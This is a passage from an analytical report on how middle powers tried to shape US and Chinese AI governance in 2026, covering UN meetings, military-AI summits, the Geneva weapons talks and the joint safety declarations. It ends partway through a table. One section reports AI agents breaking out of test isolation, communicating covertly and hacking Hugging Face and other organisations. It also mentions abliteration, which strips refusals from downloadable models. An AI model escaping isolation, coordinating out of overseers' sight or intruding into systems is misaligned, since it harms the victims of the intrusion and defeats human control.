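No Chinese company spoke, according to the list of briefers in Xinhua's Chinese-language report. DeepSeek and Moonshot had been expected, according to Zhang (2026) in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*. The Council heard two American developers ask for international standards but did not hear whether their Chinese competitors would accept them.

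France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting and urged governments to write common rules within the UN. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to make AI central to the country's G20 presidency in 2027.

Kratsios said the speed of progress was no reason to pause development or "to constrain it with new global governance structures", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He accepted that governments should talk, but said their talks should not "drift towards global governance". He said each country should build its own expertise and make its own laws, and international bodies could help by sharing good practice. Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

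Fu Cong asked for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders. He wanted humans to keep the final say over military uses of AI, and developing countries to have a stronger voice. But much of his speech was directed at the United States. He criticised "certain major Powers" for seeking "digital hegemony" and forming a technology clique, then invited governments to join China's World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

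The meeting was a briefing, and press accounts report no resolution or joint statement from it. A day later, Xi arrived at the White House for the summit that produced the warning channel for AI incidents. The channel resembles what Bengio and Altman had asked for, but the Council deserves little credit for it because the two governments had already been discussing it. France got both powers to attend and state their positions, which is the first level of the scale.

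### A meeting place and a contest

Some of the disagreement is about wording. The UN (2026) describes the Dialogue as a place to "share best practices", which is very close to what Kratsios said international bodies ought to do. Beijing has not proposed that UN inspectors examine DeepSeek's models. The central UN role China describes would give developing countries more say and more help with technology, neither of which would do much to restrict Chinese developers.

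The underlying difference between the United States and China is over who should have a say. The United States leads in frontier AI and has little to gain from a forum where every country has an equal vote. It prefers groups of countries that share its approach. China can expect more sympathy in the General Assembly, where the Group of 77 developing countries usually speaks jointly with it.

China calls the UN the main channel but is also recruiting for the Shanghai organisation. In July 2026 its UN mission briefed representatives of more than 70 countries and international organisations on its plans for the organisation. After the September summit, a foreign ministry spokesman described bilateral talks with Washington as an "important pathway" for AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Beijing seems as ready as Washington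 to hold direct talks on the risks that worry it most.

Smaller states have responded by joining more than one initiative. Tanner and colleagues list Costa Rica and El Salvador among ten new members of Pax Silica, an American-led group on supply chains for chips, minerals and AI, which held its summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June. Less than two weeks later, El Salvador co-chaired the UN Dialogue that the United States had opposed. This is sensible for a small country because it gives El Salvador access to both camps, though there is no sign that it has used that access to pass messages or proposals between them.

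A vote in late November 2026 showed that broad support for the UN's work can break up quickly. The Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The United States and the European Union objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft came from Russia, and RAPSI, a Russian legal news agency, describes it as supporting the Panel and the Dialogue, which the EU had welcomed in February.

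The wording may have differed in ways that mattered to the Europeans. Still, the contrast suggests that it helped to have Spain and Costa Rica lead the drafting in 2025. Governments that would support the two bodies in a text from two middling states were much less willing to do so in one from Moscow. The best argument for middle powers at the UN is probably that they can start an institution that would have lost support if a great power had sponsored it.

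Middle powers may still be unable to bring the United States and China together in the General Assembly. Australia could bypass India's objection to the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996 because the nuclear powers already supported the text. On AI, the objector is the United States, which has most of the computing power, and outvoting it does not change its policy. Another difficulty, according to the Carnegie Endowment, is that private companies hold most of the capability, and they have no seat in the Assembly.

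The United States and China supported each other's resolutions in 2024, when both governments wanted to be seen cooperating, but American support ended with a change of president. Participants in the Brookings discussion doubted that the Assembly would achieve much of substance unless the two countries first cooperated on particular problems, such as how to respond to an incident involving a freely downloadable model. The UN would then help by persuading the other 191 members to adopt what the two had worked out.

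## Military AI: the REAIM summits and the Geneva weapons talks

The UN's new panel and dialogue leave out military AI. Governments have discussed it in UN talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention, and at three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023. Middle powers wrote most of the drafts at both the talks and the summits.

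### Three summits

| Summit | Host | Text | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Netherlands, with South Korea | Call to Action | 50 to 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | South Korea | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Spain | Pathways to Action | 35 on the day, later 45; 85 states attended | No | No |

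In The Hague, governments promised to use military AI in line with their legal obligations and without undermining security, stability or accountability. *Toppmöte om militär AI gav vaga resultat*, a Computer Sweden article relaying a Reuters report, puts the number of signatories at 60. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, puts it at more than 50. The United States and China could both sign because the text required so little of them. The hosts did not invite Russia, and Israel attended without signing. Researchers complained that the text did not address AI-guided drones or the danger of AI escalating a conflict.

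The Seoul text went further than the first. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs summarises it as a set of principles on international law, meaningful human control and accountability. It received more endorsements than the first text, but China, which had endorsed the first, did not endorse it.

The Spanish summit tried to turn principles into tasks for defence ministries. Its document, published by REAIM (2026), asks governments to review the legality of AI-enabled weapons, consider risk assessments before using them, and write testing requirements into doctrine and procurement. It also asks them to keep audit trails, train operators and name an official responsible for these measures. Governments are asked to exchange review methods with each other and to consider crisis-communication arrangements and visits to each other's facilities. The document also warns that advances in AI, up to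 superintelligence, may outpace methods of checking military systems.

On the day, 35 of the 85 governments present signed the declaration. The list of signatories kept by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *A Coruña Declaration*, has since grown to 45. It includes Australia, Japan, Britain, Ukraine and Pakistan, but not India, Brazil or Israel.

Several delegates told Reuters that strained relations between the United States and Europe had made some countries wary of signing anything jointly, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The superpowers' record fits her explanation, since each text was more specific than the last and fewer of them endorsed it. But the American government had also changed between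 Seoul and A Coruña, and the new one was refusing to endorse multilateral texts on civilian AI too.

Neither power appears to have published a formal reason for staying out in 2026. China's delegate, Li Chijiang, told the summit that countries should abandon their "obsession with absolute military advantage" and support the UN's role, according to the foreign ministry readout translated in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. This may suggest that Beijing disliked a process run outside the UN. Jin Liang, a reporter for the state-run Beijing Daily, wrote that China found the principles vague, feared they would lock in Western countries' lead, and needed room to catch up. He attributed the American refusal to a wish to keep the US lead and to write rules only with like-minded states. His account is a journalist's reading, not a statement of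 policy, and is more generous to China than to the United States.

Jin and the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, both described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma. If they are right, no declaration could solve it. Their description fits rules that would slow an attack, such as a requirement for a person to approve each target, but it does not fit much of the Spanish text. An army that tests its weapons properly is better off whether or not its rivals do the same, because a system that misidentifies targets also endangers its owner.

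### What the Americans and Chinese say for themselves

In the same week as the Hague summit, the United States published its own political declaration on military AI. It had 12 points, including one on "appropriate levels of human judgment", and was not legally binding. The declaration dismayed campaigners for a treaty. In Gizmodo's *First-Ever International Killer Robots Summit Was a Human Rights Flop*, Ousman Noor of Stop Killer Robots called it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years", and thought it weaker than what American diplomats were already saying at the UN. Dozens of governments later endorsed a revised version, but China did not.

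China had set out its position in a paper for a UN weapons conference in December 2021. China wanted all countries to obey humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians in war, and opposed the use of AI "to seek absolute military superiority", according to the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*. In A Coruña, Li added that weapon systems must always stay under human control and that China would not join an AI arms race.

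In these positions and in the Spanish text, humanitarian law applies to military AI and people keep a role. The Chinese wording is the strictest if taken literally, though the readout does not explain what "control" would require of a commander. The Spanish wording is closer to the American and says that AI should support human judgement, not replace it, with a degree of human involvement that depends on the circumstances. The United States turned down a text whose central idea it had published three years earlier, which suggests that it objected more to making a joint commitment than to the idea.

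The Spanish document left out the hardest subject, human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. A commission of experts created at the first summit had recommended a binding agreement to keep humans in charge of such decisions. Biden and Xi had already endorsed the principle in 2024, but only as a bilateral political understanding. When the General Assembly voted in 2025 on a resolution about AI and nuclear risk, every nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained, RSIS notes.

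### How the Geneva talks work

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Governments add a protocol to it for each kind of weapon they want to restrict, most recently in 2003. They decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a protocol, a mandate to negotiate one or even a meeting's agenda. They have been discussing autonomous weapons there for more than a decade.

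Smaller states have used votes in the General Assembly to show how isolated the objectors are. Austria led the first resolution on autonomous weapons, which an Assembly committee approved in November 2023 by 164 votes to five, with eight abstentions, according to Computer Weekly's *UN disarmament body calls for global action on autonomous weapons*. In 2024 only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against a follow-up (Human Rights Watch, 2025). By October 2026 the United States and Israel had joined those three in opposing a resolution that called for negotiations. It still passed by 163 votes to five, and China was among nine countries that abstained.

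The Netherlands chaired the convention's expert group from 2024 to 2026. The group's mandate was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Dutch chair wrote a rolling text, as the negotiators of the chemical weapons ban had done, and revised it after each round. Brazil announced in September 2025 that 42 countries considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

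The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The Dutch foreign minister called this an important step that his country had helped to shape (The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*), while Human Rights Watch (2026) described the report as "significantly watered down". The news agency RBC-Ukraine reported that American and Russian delegates had spent about 15 hours amending the draft and had removed a requirement for a person to check targets identified by AI before a strike. The chair kept everyone in the process, but the report lost the clause that would have constrained armed forces most.

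### The decision of November 2026

The convention's parties met from 16 November to decide what should follow. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of the next two years (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States proposed five years of talks on a non-binding text.

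Russia began by blocking the agenda because it objected to observers such as the European Union and campaign groups taking part in the debate. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat presiding, had to continue the discussion in private.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes what happened to the mandate next. Løvold's employer, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, but his account is detailed. A clear majority had backed Schialer's draft early in the week. By Thursday evening, its main terms were all in brackets. On Friday, the "protocol" became an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, both terms were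 gone, and the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over two years.

The expert group can recommend whether the instrument should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that it could also be seen as falling short. Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute campaigns for a treaty, said governments had decided it was enough to keep talking for a fourteenth year.

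The group's new mandate goes slightly further than the 2023 one, because its task is now to produce an instrument, not only to list what one might contain. Washington had asked for five years and a non-binding result, but accepted two years with the legal status open. Diplomats speaking to The Guardian accused the Russians of bad faith but said the American delegates had looked for a way to reach consensus. This is some evidence that pressure from the smaller states influenced American diplomacy, though Washington gave up little because it can still veto a binding protocol in 2028.

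### American, Russian and Chinese positions

The United States argues that humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons and that guidelines would help armed forces apply it. In 2021, its delegation told the convention's previous review conference that a non-binding text would clarify what the law requires and promote responsible behaviour (Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*). The Red Cross replies that existing law does not adequately address the particular risks of these weapons. Russia had not stated a public position before the November meeting, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, but it has resisted binding rules for years. Its delegation reportedly said in Geneva that it had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

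China's position is less clear. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) listed it among 40 countries that wanted new law, but "on use only", which would leave a country free to develop and stockpile the weapons. China abstained in October 2026. Three weeks later in Geneva, it was among the states that said they supported a new protocol or were open to one, according to The Guardian's report as carried by Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*, calls this a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". China can easily maintain this position while Russia and the United States object. If a broker persuaded those two to drop their objections, it would become clear whether China's support was sincere.

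Middle powers also disagreed among themselves. The Guardian counted South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany among the opponents of a binding law. NPR's account, cited in IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, puts France and Germany among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for one. A Reuters report probably reconciles the two accounts, since it said Britain, France and Germany proposed negotiations that left the legal status open. South Korea's place on the Guardian's list is awkward because it co-founded REAIM. It also has an arms industry that builds AI-based weapons.

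### Whether any armed force changed what it does

No American or Chinese doctrine, weapons review or purchase is known to have changed because of REAIM or the Geneva talks. American policy seems to have influenced the diplomacy instead. The Pentagon issued a new directive on autonomous weapons a few weeks before the Hague summit, and the political declaration followed it. China's main commitments, to humanitarian law and against seeking superiority, date from 2021. The Hague text reached the second level of the scale. The Geneva mandate, which both governments accepted, barely reached that level, and the A Coruña summit reached only the first.

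The Spanish text could more plausibly affect the 45 governments that endorsed it, since it includes measures an outsider could look for, such as a testing clause in a contract or a named official. But it doesn't require governments to report, and the summit ended without a host for a fourth summit. At A Coruña, UN representatives also approved work on a list of voluntary measures for companies that supply military AI, according to heise online's *Artificial Intelligence*.

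### Going ahead without the superpowers

Many supporters of a treaty now want to leave the consensus forum. Human Rights Watch has argued since 2021 for an independent process like those that produced the bans on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions, in which willing states would agree on rules first and then pressure the rest. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said in November that governments can negotiate such a treaty in 15 months. RSIS makes a milder case for REAIM, arguing that it began as a middle-power project and could continue as one if it stops producing documents and works on putting the existing ones into practice.

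The objection is that such rules would bind the countries that matter least. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine or cluster-munition treaties. Turkey, South Korea and other producers that opposed binding law in Geneva might also stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, leaving mostly members with no such weapons to give up.

Defenders of the landmine ban answer that it made the weapon disreputable even among states outside it. That stigma could be harder to create for autonomous weapons. A landmine is easy to recognise, but the same drone may attack with or without a person's approval, depending on its software. An investigator looking at the wreckage may be unable to tell which happened, so a government accused of letting a machine choose its targets could deny it.

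Middle powers have more influence as customers. Australia, Japan and Britain endorsed the Spanish text and buy American weapons. If they refused to buy AI-enabled systems that had not passed the tests described in the text, American manufacturers would have a commercial reason to run those tests, regardless of what the US government had signed. This would not put the same pressure on Chinese manufacturers, which do not sell weapons to these governments.

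## The joint appeals of September and November 2026

Middle-power leaders also tried to reach civilian AI developers directly in the autumn of 2026. President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway initiated the first of two joint appeals. Twenty countries and the European Commission issued it in New York on 21 September. The second was a declaration that France sponsored in Paris on 9 November. Only six governments backed it, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed it.

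### Break-ins and warnings

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July, which helped prompt the September call. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic and Meta also revealed that their models had hacked other organisations during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

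People inside the industry also issued warnings. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said AI could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, put the chance of that above 10%. Days later Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI called for slower development.

Governments that want to regulate an industry usually have to argue with it, but Stubb and Støre could cite the AI industry's own leaders. Even so, they asked for less than the executives had, because they did not call for a slowdown, which Washington and Beijing had both rejected, according to Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global*. Leaving it out made the text easier for the two powers to accept, and probably for some of the signatories.

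### What the leaders asked for

The signatories of the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) made three demands:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by qualified outsiders with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also ensure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluations.
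- UN members should use the international arrangements they already have and consider founding a new institution. It would set standards, make verification possible and call governments together when AI systems reached certain levels of capability.

The institution could not work without the testing and reporting. Governments would first have to agree on a threshold, such as a model being able to break into well-defended networks without human help. Someone would then have to test new models against it, using access that only developers can give. If a model crossed the threshold, the institution would call governments together. The leaders did not propose a threshold or say what governments should do once they met. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) also points out that the call is not binding and does not itself create an agency or a testing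 regime.

Testing before deployment would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents escaped during a test. The leaders mentioned such incidents as a reason to act but did not ask for any particular precautions while companies train or test a model.

Stubb told Politico that he and Støre would prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, within the UN, according to the Romanian outlet DCNews. The comparison is of limited help because the two leading powers in AI are also the two that most need inspecting. The agency's inspectors mainly check that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting material to make them, while the recognised nuclear powers accept inspections voluntarily.

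### Who signed in September

The original text has 22 signatures from the European Commission and 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Press counts differ because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the Commission. DCNews reported 22 states, while *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries plus the Commission. The organisers left the text open for other leaders to endorse, but no later additions are known.

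The United States and China did not sign, and neither did Britain, France, Italy, Poland, India, Japan or South Korea. Only eight of the EU's 27 members signed in their own right. Singapore was the only signatory from East or South-East Asia. Albanese, who also wanted a US–China pact on AI, signed for Australia.

The group was wide, but its leaders threatened no penalty, so Washington or Beijing risked only some embarrassment by refusing. The Netherlands does have more leverage than most, because makers of advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. The EU has a large market.

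### Three days before the summit

Stubb and Støre released the call three days before Trump and Xi met in Washington. Stubb argued that guardrails would be in the interest of both the United States and China. He was flexible about the new institution's form, saying that people should not reject it just because it came under the UN. DCNews took this as a reference to Trump's dislike of the UN.

Støre hoped that the G7 and Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 would take up the subject, since both groups are more focused than the UN. The G20 is more useful for reaching both powers because China is not in the G7.

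AI incidents were already on the summit's agenda when the leaders made their call. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, had proposed such a system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, the day before the call. The organisers must have shown a draft to 20 governments by then, so American officials may have known the call was coming, but nothing public connects the draft to Bessent's proposal. The two presidents agreed at the summit to create a warning channel. The call may have made it slightly more awkward for them to finish without an agreement on AI.

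Neither government appears to have answered the call directly. Kratsios left little doubt about the American position on a new institution when he spoke to the Security Council two days later. Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts this position even with Xi's.

China's absence is harder to explain. Its diplomats say the UN should have a central role in AI governance, and its officials have warned about losing control of AI, so it could have supported much of the text. It may have been reluctant to join an initiative led by two NATO members while it was recruiting for its own organisation in Shanghai. Neither superpower took part, and the September call does not reach the first level of the scale.

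### Years of negotiation

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the call, but AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, thought it was too timid. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, told a news agency that governments were losing control of the companies that make AI, not of the technology. He said a global agreement would take years to negotiate, while the companies carried on. According to the Swiss financial site cash.ch, he wanted the EU and the US government to enforce existing European legislation and laws against hacking, and to make developers liable. He expected the reckless behaviour to end quickly if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

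This criticism is strongest against the European Commission, which signed the call and is responsible for enforcing the EU's rules on general-purpose models. It is weaker when applied to the United States, where enforcement depends partly on an administration that does not want tighter control. Neither European fines nor American prosecutions would give the United States and China a way to warn each other about an accident.

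Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave the usual reply to such objections when he explained why he signed. He wrote that the risks cross borders, so effective safeguards need international cooperation. Both arguments can be right, because governments can use their existing laws without waiting for a treaty, and doing so might give them more to offer in the negotiations.

### What the signatories promised in Paris

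President Emmanuel Macron held his meeting on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 people took part in person or by video, including Altman, Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Bessent. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the meeting followed up talks between leaders and AI executives at the G7 summit in Evian in June.

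The resulting declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), cites the September call as part of its groundwork. The declaration is longer and more practical than the September call, but some demands became weaker once companies were among the signatories.

| | September call | Paris declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 20 countries and the European Commission | Six governments, ten companies and four civil-society groups |
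| Outside testing | Mandatory testing before deployment, plus independent evaluation | Developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Shutdown | Not covered | Developers can stop a model, including during training and internal use |
| Incidents | Governments share reports | Governments and companies share reports and early signs of danger |
| International body | Explore an institution for standards and verification | Explore whether a cooperation mechanism for incidents would help |
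| Capability thresholds | Convene states when a model crosses one, but none specified | None |

The signatories promised a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. It would focus on misuse, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and on models that escape human control. They also agreed to publish their non-sensitive results in a standard format and to create a public repository. The safety institutes' international network would help make the results comparable.

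The repository might eventually be useful in dealings between the United States and China. Chinese officials could get test results for American models from a source other than the US government, and could perhaps repeat some of the tests on Chinese models. But the results that would most reassure a rival are often sensitive, and the signatories are not required to publish sensitive results.

Developers agreed to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They acknowledged the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, including by "abliteration", or altering a downloadable model to stop it refusing harmful requests. The promise of a shutdown mechanism is the clearest improvement on the September text, because it applies to the period in which the summer's break-ins occurred. Governments recognised the need for laws that make clear who is responsible when an AI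 system causes large-scale damage, including across borders.

The section on incidents is more tentative. The signatories saw value in classifying incidents the same way and promptly sharing information about serious ones among governments and companies. They did not set a deadline for reporting incidents or say which office should receive the reports. Governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

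### Two lists of governments

The governments that signed are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). All except France had also signed the September call. Fifteen other countries that signed in September, including Australia, Germany and Singapore, did not sign this time.

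The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has a longer list, which adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Japan at least did not sign. Its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, joined the meeting and spoke about loss of control, but her chief cabinet secretary said the next day that it was too early to decide on a particular approach, according to ASCII's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026). The British government's account, 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), says that Prime Minister Andy Burnham thanked Macron for his work but does not mention him signing anything. The nine governments on the Dutch list are the same nine that ABC Color says attended, counting France as host, so the Dutch foreign ministry probably published a list of participants by mistake.

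The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The Dutch list leaves out Sakana AI, a Japanese company. The declaration is open to others, though no later endorsements are known. Google, Meta and the Chinese developers were absent.

### Reaching American developers without their government

OpenAI and Anthropic train some of the world's most capable models, so their promise may do more for safety than promises from another dozen governments. Macron obtained their signatures even though the United States did not sign. Bessent's participation suggests that the Trump administration knew about the declaration and was at least willing to let American companies join it.

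The companies that signed needed little persuading. At the Evian summit in June, Altman had asked for an "international forum" where countries could draw up guardrails, and said that safety should not be left to technology companies (Newsday, 2026). The signatures are therefore better evidence of which companies already wanted such rules than of Macron's ability to persuade a reluctant one. Google and Meta, which had both signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, did not sign this text.

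The Élysée said the declaration was the first to bring together company commitments to a coordinated international response. That is true only in a narrow sense, since sixteen developers, one of them Chinese, had already made commitments in Seoul. Those commitments were in some ways stricter, because each company had to set a limit on risk and publish its framework by the next summit. The Paris text has no deadline, so it will be harder to tell whether a company has broken its promise or not yet kept it.

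Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacks teeth, and notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* adds that nobody has explained how governments will enforce the commitments. The best answer is the signatories' commitment in the declaration to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. A government could turn the promises into law and penalise companies that broke them.

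For an American developer, however, this depends on the US government. The federal scheme for giving the government early access to models is voluntary, and foreign regulators have authority over American companies only in the regulators' own markets. A Canadian or French regulator could block the sale of an untested model in its country, but would have trouble ordering a pause in a training run in Texas.

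Washington can also block this access. In June it ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from two of its models, and it could use the same power to prevent evaluators in Paris or Ottawa from examining a new one, even if the companies were willing to admit them. The declaration promises access only in line with "existing practices and arrangements", which leaves room for an export-control order.

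That order had given France a second reason to court the companies. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that Macron led talks in Evian on supplying advanced models through "trusted partners" and planned to press for European access. Safety commitments and access might go together, since a developer could see a country with good evaluators as a safer place to offer its strongest models. But a government that depends on a company for access may hesitate to accuse it of breaking a commitment.

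The route does not yet extend to China. No Chinese company signed, and the record since Seoul gives little reason to think that a signature alone would change a Chinese company's behavior. American companies can adopt shutdown mechanisms and report accidents without falling behind, because these measures protect them whatever their Chinese competitors do. They would find it much harder to delay a model because of a declaration that those competitors had not signed.

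The Paris declaration gets halfway to the first level of the scale, because a senior American official attended and China did not. No American policy is known to have changed because of it. If OpenAI or Anthropic now tells foreign governments about incidents, that would be a real achievement for the middle powers, though the concession would have come from companies rather than the American government.

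### Britain takes the subject to the G20

Burnham had already begun to follow the route Støre favoured. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported on 22 September that Burnham was presenting Britain as an honest broker for a global agreement. Not joining the September call might have helped him do this, because the group behind it was publicly pressing the two powers.

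At the end of November Burnham named the proposed agreement the "Manchester Compact" and gave it four aims, set out in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and intervene; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check developers' work; and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham was particularly worried about AI systems that improve themselves without human direction. He offered other countries the help of Britain's AI Security Institute, which is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

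The institute has tested American frontier models itself, which gives Britain experience that most of the September signatories lack. But the politics are no easier. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), relaying a Politico analysis, says the plan has to reconcile, on a very tight timetable, American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies. The G20 works by consensus, so either Washington or Beijing can refuse the compact or insist on weaker wording.

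## The direct talks between the United States and China, 2023 to 2026

By the end of November 2026, while Britain was still drafting its compact, Trump and Xi had met three times that year and discussed AI each time. No other government officially took part in those conversations, so they give some idea of how far the two powers will go without a broker.

### Geneva and Lima

In California in November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley Park summit, Biden and Xi agreed to begin government talks on AI. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council led the American side, and Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, according to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). China's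 internet regulator and the US Department of Commerce also sent representatives.

Each delegation explained which risks worried it and what its government was doing about them. The Chinese protested against American restrictions on their AI industry and said they wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. The Chinese foreign ministry reported little agreement beyond the observation that AI brings both opportunities and risks. The two governments did not hold a second round while Biden was in office.

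Biden and Xi went further on 16 November 2024 at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima, where they agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already taken this position on its own, so only China changed its position. The agreement covers the decision itself but not the AI that might detect an incoming attack or recommend a response, so a president with a few minutes to act on a computer's warning would still count as being in control. The two leaders also provided no way to check that either country was complying.

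### AI moves to the trade negotiators

Trump's trip to Beijing in May 2026 was the first visit to China by an American president since 2017, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). Tsinghua CISS records that he and Xi agreed there to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both governments were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing the technology.

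Diplomats and technology officials had run the Geneva meeting. In 2026 the two governments assigned talks on AI mainly to their trade negotiators, who met often and had a working channel, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai that cites Reuters. The analysis predicted that the change would shift the dialogue towards trade-related subjects such as export controls. By 21 July five anonymous sources had told Reuters about a plan to hold talks in September, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side, according to Quartz (2026).

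Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has AI in its headline but covers the subject in one sentence, at the end of a report about trade. China's commerce ministry later described the discussion as the first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). In New York, the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

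### Two versions of the September agreement

Trump and Xi opened their Washington summit on 24 September with different messages on AI. Trump had written that morning that he wanted to leave AI as it was and that this was "China's position also". Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026).

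The United States and China issued separate texts on AI on 26 September rather than a joint one. The American version is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which Tulsa Today reprinted as *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese version is the seventh of eight points in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

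| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
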